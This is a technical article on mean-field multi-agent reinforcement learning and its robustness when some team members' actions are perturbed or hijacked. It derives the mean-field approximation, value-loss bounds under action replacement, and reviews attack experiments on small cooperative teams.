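# Robust mean-field multi-agent reinforcement learning under adversarial action perturbation

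## Cooperative teams and the mean-field approximation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. In a cooperative team, all agents receive the same reward and try to maximize it over time. Researchers have applied this approach to robot swarms, traffic control and voltage control in power grids, where a team can have hundreds or thousands of agents. Learning at that scale usually relies on a mean-field approximation, in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the others rather than to their individual actions.

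Robust mean-field multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with teams of this kind when some members stop behaving as trained. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a thousand-robot swarm in which a few robots have software or hardware errors, encounter hazards, or are taken over by an adversary. These failures can make the whole team fail, partly because the healthy robots respond to an average that includes the faulty ones.

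### One reward, many agents

At time t, each agent i in a team of N agents is in a local state $s^i_t$, such as its position and battery charge, and picks an action $a^i_t$ from a finite list. The states and actions of all agents together are $s_t$ and $a_t$. The state distribution $\mu_t$ gives the share of agents in each local state, and the mean action $\nu_t$ gives the share taking each action. If 30 of 100 robots turn left, the "left" entry of $\nu_t$ is 0.3.

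A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action. In the model of Li and colleagues every agent follows the same trained cooperative policy, $\pi_\beta(a^i \mid s^i, \mu)$, which depends on the agent's own local state and on the state distribution. All agents then receive one reward, $R(s_t, a_t, \mu_t, \nu_t)$. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away has about 36% of its face value. The team value is the expected discounted sum,

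$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, \mu_t, \nu_t)\Big].$$

The value function is the same sum from a given starting point, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \mid s_0 = s]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at time t. The Q-function fixes the first joint action as well and lets the agents follow the policy afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_\pi(s')\big].$$

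Since $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_\pi(s, a)$ over the actions that the policy picks, substitution gives the Bellman equation,

$$Q_\pi(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s', a'}\big[Q_\pi(s', a')\big],$$

which ties the value of acting now to the value of acting one step later. Most learning algorithms guess Q, observe a reward and a next state, and nudge the guess towards the right-hand side.

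This is routine for a single agent with five actions. For a team, the $a$ in Q is a joint action, made up of one choice per agent, so $N$ agents with $k$ actions each have $k^N$ joint actions. With five actions each, ten agents have 9,765,625 joint actions and a hundred agents have $5^{100}$, roughly $8 \times 10^{69}$. A full table needs an entry for each joint action in every state. Neural networks reduce the storage, but *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) points out that exploring joint actions and learning to coordinate can still take a great deal of data and computation.

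If each agent instead learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment, the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods no longer hold, because that environment keeps changing as the teammates learn.

### From teammates to their average

In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) proposed a solution that much later work builds on. Their setting is more general, since each agent $i$ has its own reward and its own $Q^i$. A team is the special case in which all the rewards are the same.

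They begin by assuming that $Q^i$ splits into terms that each involve agent i and one neighbour. With $N_i$ neighbours in the set $\mathcal{N}(i)$,

$$Q^i(s, a) = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(i)} Q^i(s, a^i, a^k).$$

Each action is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen action, so the third of five actions is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The average of the neighbours' lists is their mean action $\nu^i$. Each neighbour's action is this mean plus a deviation, $a^k = \nu^i + \delta^k$, and the deviations sum to zero by construction.

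A Taylor expansion of each pairwise term around the mean gives

$$Q^i(s, a^i, a^k) = Q^i(s, a^i, \nu^i) + \nabla Q^i \cdot \delta^k + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^k \cdot H_k\, \delta^k,$$

where the gradient is taken at the mean and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between the mean and $a^k$. Averaging over the neighbours removes the middle term, because the deviations cancel. What remains is

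$$Q^i(s, a) = Q^i(s, a^i, \nu^i) + \frac{1}{2N_i} \sum_k \delta^k \cdot H_k\, \delta^k \;\approx\; Q^i(s, a^i, \nu^i).$$

Dropping the last sum leaves a function of the agent's own action and its neighbours' average action, instead of every neighbour's individual action. For a team of 100 agents, each with five actions, the $5^{100}$ joint actions produce only about 4.6 million distinct team averages. A network that takes the average as input also stays the same size as the team grows.

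How much does the dropped sum cost? Yang and colleagues require Q to be M-smooth in the neighbour's action, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. Each term $\delta^k \cdot H_k \delta^k$ then lies between −2M and 2M, and they expect the terms to cancel roughly when the neighbours are alike. A slightly sharper bound follows from the average squared length of the deviations, which is exactly $1 - \|\nu^i\|^2$:

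$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{M}{2}\big(1 - \|\nu^i\|^2\big).$$

The bound does not depend on the number of neighbours, so adding more does not by itself lower it. It is zero when all neighbours take the same action and 0.4M when they spread evenly over five actions. The terms need not cancel, since they are all positive or zero if Q curves upwards in the neighbour's action.

In a toy game from the same work, agents on a 3 × 3 grid point up or down, and an agent earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its four neighbours point the same way as it does. The pairwise form fits this exactly, with 2 for a neighbour that agrees and −2 for one that disagrees. If the agent and three of its neighbours point up, the true value is (2 + 2 + 2 − 2)/4 = 1. If x is a neighbour's "up" coordinate, the curve $4x^2 - 2$ joins the two pairwise values, 2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = 0. At the mean, x = 0.75, the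 curve gives 0.25, and the dropped sum is the 0.75 difference from the true value. A straight line through the same two points, $4x - 2$, gives 1 with no error.

The straight line works for any finite list of actions, since

$$\frac{1}{N_i} \sum_k Q^i(s, a^i, a^k) = \sum_b \nu^i(b)\, Q^i(s, a^i, b)$$

holds exactly. So for discrete actions the Taylor step is harmless if the learned function comes out linear in the mean action, and the heavier assumption is the pairwise split made at the start. The split uses the same function for every neighbour, so it cannot register that one neighbour matters more than another. It also leaves out anything that depends on two particular neighbours acting together. And in a team with a shared reward, some of the reward comes from what distant agents do to each other, which reaches agent i as noise.

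### Mean-field Q-learning and actor-critic

Mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q) repeats a short cycle. Every agent draws an action, given the latest mean action of its neighbours. The agents compute the new means, act, and store the rewards and the next state. Each agent then moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards the observed target,

$$Q^i(s, a^i, \nu^i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q^i(s, a^i, \nu^i) + \alpha\big[r^i + \gamma\, v^i(s')\big],$$

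where $v^i(s')$ is the average of $Q^i$ over the agent's own policy in the next state. In the toy game, an agent that points down among four neighbours pointing down earns 2; with α = 0.1 and no future to add, an estimate of 0.82 rises to about 0.94. Actions come from a Boltzmann policy, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^i/\tau)$, so that a high temperature τ means near-random choice and a low one means near-greedy choice. (Yang and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign, which, read literally, would favour the worst actions.)

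Mean-field actor-critic (MF-AC) uses the same Q-function as its critic and trains a separate policy network, the actor. It updates the actor along the gradient of $\log \pi^i(a^i \mid s)$ multiplied by $Q^i(s, a^i, \nu^i)$, so actions with a high estimated value become more likely.

Both methods have to resolve a circular dependence, because the actions determine the mean and the choice of action depends on the mean. MF-Q does this by using the previous mean. Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note in *Decentralized Mean Field Games* that agents then respond well to what their neighbours did a moment ago, but may lose performance when the neighbours have since changed their actions.

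Yang and colleagues prove that MF-Q converges to the values of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The theorem assumes, among other things, that every stage of the game has an equilibrium that is either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point. For agents with two actions, the proof that the mean action converges requires a temperature above K/2, where K measures how steeply Q varies with the action, but the theorem also requires the policy to become greedy, which means the temperature must fall to zero. Because these requirements conflict, the case for the method rests more on experiments than on the theorem.

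In the most team-like of these, the Gaussian Squeeze, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and the system's score depends on the total x through $x\, e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}$. With 100 agents, all the methods did very well. With 500 and 1,000, MF-Q and MF-AC found good allocations after a few iterations, while the four comparison methods failed to learn. The tie at 100 agents is not very informative because the score peaks at a total of about 445, and 100 agents choosing at random already produce an average total of 450. The larger runs are a better test because 1,000 random agents produce an average total of 4,500, where the score is practically zero.

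Results were more mixed in a battle game between two armies of 64 agents. After 2,000 rounds of self-play training, MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, but independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC. Using the mean action helps, but the choice of learning algorithm can matter just as much.

### Mean-field control

An older line of work, rooted in statistical physics and control theory, starts from the population and lets the number of agents go to infinity. In its cooperative form, mean-field control, the goal is to find the policy that does best when the whole population follows it. Carmona and Laurière give the current discrete-time formulation, in which they minimise costs and let the model depend on the joint distribution of states and actions. The version below uses rewards and the two summaries μ and ν instead.

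One representative agent stands for all. Its reward is $r(s, a, \mu, \nu)$ and its next local state has distribution $P(\cdot \mid s, a, \mu, \nu)$. A central planner chooses a decision rule $h(a \mid s)$ for everyone. The rule fixes the mean action, $\nu(a) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, h(a \mid s)$, and moves the state distribution to

$$\mu'(s') = \sum_{s, a} \mu(s)\, h(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, \mu, \nu).$$

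Individual luck has averaged out of this equation. Without a random shock that hits all agents at once, the population moves deterministically, and the planner faces an ordinary control problem whose state is the distribution μ itself:

$$V(\mu) = \max_h \Big\{ \sum_{s,a} \mu(s)\, h(a \mid s)\, r(s, a, \mu, \nu) + \gamma\, V(\mu') \Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is the population's Q-function, $Q(\mu, h)$. Under continuity and boundedness conditions, each application of the right-hand side multiplies the distance between two candidate value functions by at most γ, so repeated application converges to the unique solution.

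Their running example is a network of computers, each defended or not and infected or not, giving four local states. For each state, the planner sets the probability that a computer asks to switch its protection on or off. The planner's objective penalizes both protection and infections. A hundred computers have $4^{100}$ configurations, but there are only 176,851 ways to divide them among the four states. As the number of computers goes to infinity, three proportions describe the population, since the four must sum to one.

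Approximating a finite team by its infinite limit requires three assumptions: the agents are statistically interchangeable, each has little influence on the rest, and the average behaviour of the finite team converges to the limiting distribution. For finite state and action sets without common shocks, Carmona and Laurière report that a policy's value in the N-agent team differs from its value in the limit by order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many agents.

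The MF-Q function takes one agent's action and the current average, which makes it easier to compute but less informative than the population's Q-function, which takes a distribution and a rule for everyone. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* that the current population summary need not determine the value of an action. In their two-step model, two population policies look identical at the first step and diverge at the second, so the same action in the same state against the same average has two different values. $Q(s, a^i, \nu^i)$ therefore depends on how the teammates will behave later, and it becomes outdated when any of them changes that behaviour.

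### Control and games

Mean-field control and mean-field games have similar equations and often appear together in the literature, but their goals differ. Let $J(\pi; \eta)$ be the value to one agent of playing π while the population plays η. A solution to the game is a policy η that is a best response to itself, meaning that no π gives a higher $J(\pi; \eta)$ than $J(\eta; \eta)$. The population is held fixed in this comparison because one agent is too small to affect it. In control, the planner chooses η to maximise $J(\eta; \eta)$, accounting for how a change in policy also affects the population.

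A small congestion example shows the gap between a Nash equilibrium and the cooperative optimum. Agents choose between road A, which gives a reward of 1 minus the share of agents on it, and road B, which gives 0. If each agent maximizes its own reward, road A is better than B until everyone is on it, and all end up with 0. A planner who sends a share $x$ of the agents down road A obtains an average reward of $x(1-x)$, which peaks at 1/4 when half the agents take each road. For a team, damage from an attack should be measured against the planner's 1/4. An algorithm that converges to a Nash equilibrium, as MF-Q does in theory, reaches the team's best value only if the equilibrium it finds is also the cooperative optimum.

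### Agents that are not interchangeable

Li and colleagues address the objection that if all agents were truly interchangeable, it would make no difference which of them failed. They answer that agents in real large-scale systems start from different initial conditions, occupy different local states and interact with a limited set of neighbours. This limited interaction also weakens the assumption that each agent has little influence, because one of four neighbours can move a local mean action by a quarter, whereas one agent among 1,000 moves the team-wide mean by at most a thousandth in any entry.

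Theorists have relaxed, to different degrees, the assumption that all agents are interchangeable. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams* (2016) divides the team into groups whose members are interchangeable only with each other, and gives each group its own mean state and mean action. A delivery fleet of drones and vans would need one mean state and mean action for the drones and another pair for the vans.

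Subramanian and colleagues go further and let every agent keep its own reward function and policy. They also drop the assumption that an accurate global average is available. Each agent uses its own estimate of the mean field, which must be accurate only within its own neighbourhood, and only after some finite time. Subramanian and colleagues still assume that each agent's influence is negligible, which allows an agent to respond to the average alone.

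Li and colleagues build their cooperative model on this decentralised framework. The agents share a reward and run the same $\pi_\beta$, but each has its own value function,

$$V^i(s^i, \mu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s^i_0 = s^i,\ \mu_0 = \mu\Big],$$

the expected team reward given where agent i stands and how the rest of the team is spread out. A robot at a narrow crossing and one in an empty corner can run identical code and still have very different values, and the team may lose far more when the first one fails.

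## What perturbed actions do to the team's value

A robot with a stuck motor or one controlled by an intruder still takes an action at every step, but its trained policy no longer chooses that action. The wrong action can reduce the reward immediately and also lead the whole team into worse states. Both effects occur whether or not the agents respond to averages, so the loss in value is easiest to derive with each agent's action written out separately.

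### Replacing and blending actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two models of action perturbation for a single agent. In both, the agent follows a policy π, an adversary follows a policy $\bar\pi$, and a number ε between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength. Under replacement, the adversary's action takes the place of the agent's with probability ε, so the executed policy is

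$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \varepsilon\,\bar\pi(a \mid s).$$

Under blending, the agent draws an action $b$, the adversary draws $\bar b$, and the system executes $(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon \bar b$. Tessler and colleagues liken replacement to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than the one used in training.

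Whether replacement or blending harms the team more depends on how errors are penalized. Suppose that steering runs from −1 to 1, the agent steers straight (0), the adversary steers hard right (1), and ε = 0.1. The average steering is 0.1 in both models, but with replacement the vehicle turns hard right in a tenth of the steps, while with blending it drifts right by 0.1 in every step. If the penalty at each step is the square of the steering error, it averages 0.1 with replacement and 0.01 with blending. If instead the vehicle scrapes a wall whenever the error exceeds 0.05, it does so at every step with blending and at only one step in ten with replacement.

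Blending needs actions that can be averaged, such as forces or angles. A list like "left, right, wait" has no action a tenth of the way from left to right, so replacement is the natural model for teams with finitely many actions. Replacement is also easier to analyse because the expected value of a step splits into the agent's part, weighted by 1 − ε, and the adversary's part, weighted by ε, and each side can optimise its own part. Tessler and colleagues prove that an agent facing replacement has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and they give a case of blending in which the agent does better by randomising.

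Replacement also amounts to a change in the environment. From the agent's side, action a leads to the next state with probability

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s, a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(s' \mid s, a) + \varepsilon \sum_{\bar a} \bar\pi(\bar a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, \bar a),$$

and its reward mixes in the same way. The worst adversary therefore corresponds to the worst environment in an uncertainty set, which makes replacement a special case of the older theory of robust Markov decision processes.

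*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) treats ε as an upper limit on the probability of replacement and relates the policies that replacement can produce to total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. These policies all lie within distance ε of π, but replacement cannot produce every policy within that distance. For example, if π turns left 5% of the time, a policy that never turns left is only 0.05 away. Replacement cannot produce it with any ε below 1, because the agent still follows π when its action is not replaced, and so sometimes turns left.

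### From one agent to k of N

Li and colleagues carry replacement over to a team. At the start of an episode the attacker picks a set $\mathcal{K}$ of k agents and gives each a perturbation budget $\varepsilon^i$. Agent i then acts by

$$\hat\pi^i = \varepsilon^i \pi_\alpha + (1 - \varepsilon^i)\,\pi_\beta,$$

with $\varepsilon^i = 0$ for every agent outside $\mathcal{K}$ and $\varepsilon^i = 1$ for an agent under full control. The attacker does not need to know $\pi_\beta$, because the mixing happens at the output.

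Even a small budget per agent disturbs a team often. If the adversary replaces the action of each of k = 8 compromised agents independently with probability ε = 0.1 per step, all eight act normally with probability $0.9^8 = 0.43$, so at least one action is replaced in 57% of steps. Exactly one is replaced in 38% of steps, two in 15%, and three or more in about 4%.

In many steps of the multi-agent case, some compromised agents act for the team while others act against it. The damage from one adversarial action therefore depends on what the other agents do in the same step, so the separation that made the single-agent case easy no longer holds.

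### Corrupted inputs and joint attacks

An adversary can also change an agent's input and leave its policy unchanged. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies attacks in which a compromised agent observes $s^i + \delta^i$ instead of $s^i$, where the size of $\delta^i$ is at most η. The agent can then take only actions that its own policy would choose for some input near the true one. Replacing the action has no such limit and can make a robot do something that $\pi_\beta$ would never do. The two attacks are related by how sensitive the policy is to its input. If the action distribution moves by at most L in total variation per unit of input change, the input attack moves it by at most Lη.

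*SAJA* (State-Action Joint Attack; Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) perturbs both observations and actions. At each time step, its algorithm picks some agents at random and searches, by gradient steps, for a small change to their observations that leads the trained policies to a harmful joint action. It then searches for a further small change to that action. The environment still transitions from the true state. Guo and colleagues optimise the two changes in sequence because optimising them together would be a hard high-dimensional problem.

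Both searches combine two goals, a low estimate from the critic (the network that predicts the team's value) and a large distance from the original action. Distance is a goal because the critic may be wrong.

### Why a worst attack exists

Li and colleagues assume that the healthy agents keep following $\pi_\beta$ during the attack, as a deployed team would. For the attackers, these teammates are then part of the environment. They still react to the state, but by the fixed rule $\pi_\beta$.

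Suppose a single attacker sees the full state and intends the joint action b for the k compromised agents. Each of them executes its part of b with probability $\varepsilon^i$ and otherwise draws from $\pi_\beta$, as everyone else does. The lowest team value that the attacker can reach from state s satisfies

$$W(s) = \min_b \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid s, b\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[W(s') \mid s, b\big] \Big\}.$$

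This is the Bellman equation of a single-controller problem, with a minimum in place of a cooperative planner's maximum. For finite state and action sets, it has a unique solution W for the same reason that the planner's equation in mean-field control does. Choosing a minimising b in every state attains W. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for a single agent whose adversary adds bounded noise to each action.

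The attacker also chooses which agents to compromise. A finite team has finitely many sets of k agents, so one of these sets gives the lowest value. Li and colleagues use this to argue that a most harmful attack exists.

Their attackers know less than the one above, though. Each sees its own local state, the team's averages and the reward, but not the others' local states. The equation for W does not apply directly, because the attackers cannot always tell which joint state they are in. A worst attack still exists in a finite team, because an adversarial policy is then a finite list of probabilities, the team value varies continuously with them, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum. This attack can do no more harm than the fully informed one, so W is a lower bound on the team's remaining value.

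A worst attack exists, but finding it can take a lot of computation. With eight compromised agents and five actions each, the minimum over b ranges over 390,625 joint actions in every state.

### Adding up the loss

Let $V_\beta$ and $Q_\beta$ be the value function and the Q-function of the unperturbed team. The advantage of a joint action,

$$A_\beta(s, a) = Q_\beta(s, a) - V_\beta(s),$$

is what the team gains or loses by taking a once and then returning to $\pi_\beta$. Now let the compromised team run and collect rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$ Because $Q_\beta(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V_\beta(s_{t+1})$,

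$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_\beta(s_t, a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \gamma V_\beta(s_{t+1}) - V_\beta(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Each term $\gamma^{t+1} V_\beta(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the same term with a minus sign one step later. Only the rewards and $-V_\beta(s_0)$ survive, which gives the performance-difference formula:

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_\beta(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

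The total loss is the discounted sum of one-step shortfalls, $V_\beta(s_t) - Q_\beta(s_t, a_t)$, in the states that the compromised team visits. An attack can therefore do harm by taking actions with a large shortfall and by steering the team towards states where such actions are available. The formula uses only the healthy team's Q-function, but evaluates it in states that the healthy team may rarely have seen, where a learned critic is least reliable.

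A bound follows if no single agent matters too much. Suppose that changing one agent's action, with the state and all other actions held fixed, never changes $Q_\beta$ by more than B. The joint action that $\pi_\beta$ would have drawn and the one that the compromised team executes differ in at most k places. Changing these one at a time moves $Q_\beta$ by at most B each, so the expected shortfall is at most kB per step. Summing over time gives

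$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\hat\pi) \le kB\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{kB}{1-\gamma}.$$

When budgets are below 1, agent i's action changes with probability at most $\varepsilon^i$, and the sum of the budgets replaces k. If the attack stops after T steps, the bound is multiplied by $1 - \gamma^T$. If one agent's influence falls with team size as c/N, the bound becomes $c\,\xi/(1-\gamma)$, where the perturbed share ξ is the average budget over all N agents.

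B includes all later effects of the action, so it can be large. If a team earns 1 per step and γ = 0.95, its value is 20. If one robot can block a crossing and stop all reward for ten steps, that single action reduces the value by about 8. The bound for one compromised agent is then 8/0.05 = 160, although the team can lose at most 20. The bound is too high because it counts the full loss from a new blockage at every step, even when the crossing is already blocked.

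### Two teams of ten

The bound is exact for one simple team and nearly useless for another. Both teams have ten agents, a discount factor of 0.95 and a policy under which every agent works. A compromised agent idles whenever the adversary chooses its action.

In the linear team, the reward is the share of agents working. The team value is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 when all ten work. When the adversary fully controls two agents, the reward is 0.8 per step and the value falls to 16. With three, the value falls to 14. One agent changes the reward by 0.1 and has no effect on the future, so B = 0.1. The bounds for k = 2 and k = 3 are therefore 4 and 6, which exactly equal the losses.

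In the threshold team, the reward is 1 if at least eight agents work and 0 otherwise. The value stays at 20 with two compromised agents and drops to 0 with three. B is now 1, because one agent's action determines the reward when exactly seven others work. For k = 2, the bound allows a loss of 40, twice the team's value, while the true loss is zero.

Switching off agents one at a time can miss the loss from switching off several together. In the threshold team, none of the ten single-agent tests would show a loss, so an engineer who added up the results would wrongly conclude that the team was safe. Zhu and colleagues define the missed quantity as the effect of changing several agents together minus the sum of their separate effects. For three idle agents in the threshold team, this difference is the whole reward of the step.

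The table compares full control of a few agents with partial control of all ten (budgets below 1), holding the sum of the budgets fixed.

| Attack | Sum of budgets | Linear team | Threshold team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 agents, ε = 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 agents, ε = 0.2 | 2 | 16 | 13.6 |
| 3 agents, ε = 1 | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 agents, ε = 0.3 | 3 | 14 | 7.7 |

The linear team's loss depends only on the sum of the budgets. For the threshold team, an attacker with a total budget of 2 should spread it across all ten agents, because three of them will then sometimes be idle at once. An attacker with a total of 3 should concentrate it on three agents, which stops the team permanently. The sum of the budgets, and hence ξ, therefore does not by itself determine how much a team loses.

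### Bounds and tests for safety costs

Zhu and colleagues apply this kind of argument to a different quantity. Their teams receive a reward and also incur a safety cost, for instance when a robot comes too close to an obstacle, and the attacker wants to raise the cost without lowering the reward. They assume a limit $B_c$ on how much one agent's action can change the predicted cost, and they express it through $p$, the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and a constant $c_{\text{ind}}$. For k compromised agents with input changes of size η, the added cost of a one-step attack is at most

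$$2k^2\, \eta\, L\, c_{\text{ind}} \Big(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

They infer from the square that compromising more agents may do more damage than enlarging the input changes. But the square comes from the method of proof, which multiplies a bound on the probability that any of the k actions changes, kLη, by a bound on the damage if all of them change, $kB_c$. Swapping the agents' policies one at a time, as in the derivation above, gives $kL\eta B_c$, which grows in proportion to k and is six times smaller at k = 3.

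The paper's bound for a permanent attack has a second slack term for the change in the states that the team visits. This term is unnecessary because the performance-difference formula already averages over those states. The bound for an attack of limited duration omits it.

The main experiment uses six agents that jointly control two simulated robotic hands and incur a cost of 1 whenever one finger bends too far. The attack first picks the most harmful target actions for the compromised agents, assuming healthy teammates will adjust to reduce the harm, and then looks for small input changes that produce those actions. Zhu and colleagues tested it on teams from four training algorithms. When the attack aimed directly at cost, compromising three agents instead of one multiplied the added cost by 1.6, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.2 in the four teams. A square law would give a factor of 9. The results are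 consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper bound, but they fit roughly proportional growth better. They are also noisy, and in the most affected team the cost with three compromised agents was 129.8, with a standard deviation of 41.5.

Raising the limit on input changes did not always increase the measured harm. A larger limit still permits every smaller change, so the true worst-case harm cannot shrink as the limit grows. The search must therefore have missed stronger attacks, and a perfect attacker could do more harm than was measured.

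Reward and cost responded differently. With three compromised agents, the average reward was 0.3% to 2.1% above its undisturbed level in all four teams, while random noise on the same number of agents lowered it by 3% to 8%. Someone who watched only the team value would have rated the random noise as the more serious attack.

### Losses in small trained teams

Guo and colleagues directly measured how changes to actions affect reward in a simulated chase. Three trained agents chase one prey in the smaller version, and six chase two in the larger. The attack could shift each coordinate of an observation by at most 0.02 and each coordinate of an action by at most 0.05. The table shows the loss as a percentage of the undisturbed reward for teams trained with FACMAC, a method in which all agents share one critic.

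| Team | Compromised agents | Actions only | Observations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 3 agents | 2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| 3 agents | 3 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 9.9 |
| 6 agents | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 agents | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 6 agents | 3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

Action attacks reduced the team's reward more when they reached more agents, and compromising one agent did less damage in the larger team. The direction of the changes also mattered, since random changes of the same size never reduced the three-agent team's reward by more than 1.9%. The smallest measured losses are not very reliable. Each average covers 2,500 episodes whose rewards vary widely, so its standard error is about 2 points of reward, and the losses from a single compromised agent in the six-agent team were about 4 points or less.

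Guo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of perturbation reinforce each other, but the joint loss is close to the sum of the separate losses. With three compromised agents, the joint loss was 19.3 points against a sum of 20.8 in the small team, and 15.0 against 14.9 in the large one. An attacker with both kinds of access does more damage than an attacker with one, but not clearly more than the separate losses added together.

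The measured effect of an attack depends on how well the attacked team was trained. A six-agent team trained with MADDPG, an older method, earned only 33.7 points undisturbed, compared with 311.6 for FACMAC, and no attack changed its score much. It had little performance to lose, and its critic was probably a poor guide for the attack.

These losses come from slight shifts to continuous actions, so they are weak evidence of the losses under full replacement, where a compromised agent can take any action.

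Experiments on observation attacks found a contrast similar to the one between the linear and the threshold team. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested teams of three or four agents that gather food on a grid. In the strictly cooperative version, food counts only if all agents act on it at the same time. In their main attack, which does not use the agents' policies, they train a network to predict each agent's observation from the others' observations. They then change the observations so that the prediction fails, which leaves the agents with conflicting pictures of the grid.

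Returns collapsed sooner in the strictly cooperative tasks, and episodes lengthened more. With input changes of size 0.2, episodes on the smaller grid lasted 52% longer in the ordinary task and 104% longer in the cooperative one. When agents could see only two squares around them, the increases were 32% and 139%. On the larger grid, the increases were 12% and 23% with full view, and 14% and 66% with limited view. Andam and colleagues note that most studies report only the return and overlook such delays. These delays reduce a discounted team value because food gathered later is worth less.

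## How compromised teammates change the mean action

In a mean-field team, a wrong action also changes the mean action, on which the reward, the next states and the teammates' choices depend. The perturbation budgets determine how far a given attack can move that mean.

### The perturbed share and its bounds

In a very large team, the mean action is the average of the agents' mixed policies, $\hat\pi^i = \varepsilon^i \pi^i_\alpha + (1-\varepsilon^i)\,\pi^i_\beta$, where $\pi^i$ is short for $\pi(\cdot \mid s^i, \mu)$. The budgets average to ξ, so Li and colleagues write the result as

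$$\nu(a) = \xi\,\nu_\alpha(a) + (1-\xi)\,\nu_\beta(a),$$

where $\nu_\alpha$ and $\nu_\beta$ are the mean actions of a whole team following $\pi_\alpha$ or $\pi_\beta$.

This holds if the compromised agents would otherwise have behaved like everyone else. Suppose a team has 64 agents, and the eight in the front row would shoot while the other 56 would move. An attacker takes over the front row and makes it wait. The formula gives 0.875 × 0.125 ≈ 0.11 as the share of agents shooting, but the true share is now zero. Errors of this kind are to be expected when an attacker picks critical agents, because those agents are atypical.

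The bounds avoid the problem because they add up the changes agent by agent:

$$\nu - \nu_\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \varepsilon^i\,(\pi^i_\alpha - \pi^i_\beta).$$

Two policies differ most when each always picks one action and the two actions are different. Their difference is then a list with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, whose $\ell_p$ norm is $2^{1/p}$. It follows that

$$\|\hat\pi^i - \pi^i_\beta\|_p \le 2^{1/p}\varepsilon^i, \qquad \|\nu - \nu_\beta\|_p \le 2^{1/p}\xi,$$

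the second in the limit of a large team. The factor is 2 for the $\ell_1$ norm, about 1.41 for $\ell_2$ and 1 for $\ell_\infty$, which records only the largest change in any entry. Eight fully controlled agents out of 64 give ξ = 0.125, so the mean action moves by at most 0.25 in $\ell_1$ norm.

The front-row attack reaches this limit, since the "shoot" entry falls by 0.125 and the "wait" entry rises by the same amount. Most attacks do not reach it. If $\pi_\beta$ gives five actions equal probability and the attacker always picks one of them, the shift is 0.2. The mean can also stay the same when agents take the wrong actions. If one robot turns left instead of right and another turns right instead of left, the errors cancel in the average, but both robots may still hit a wall.

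### Finite teams

For a team of N agents, Li and colleagues state that

$$\Pr\Big(\big|\,\|\nu-\nu_\beta\|_p - 2^{1/p}\xi\,\big| \ge \delta\Big) \le 2\exp\!\big(-2N\delta^2/2^{2/p}\big).$$

For p = 1, the right-hand side is 0.27 at N = 64 and δ = 0.25, and 0.013 at N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. Even if it holds, the guarantee is loose for small teams. With eight of 64 agents compromised, it allows an error as large as the maximum shift in up to 27% of steps. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95% probability would take about 2,950 agents.

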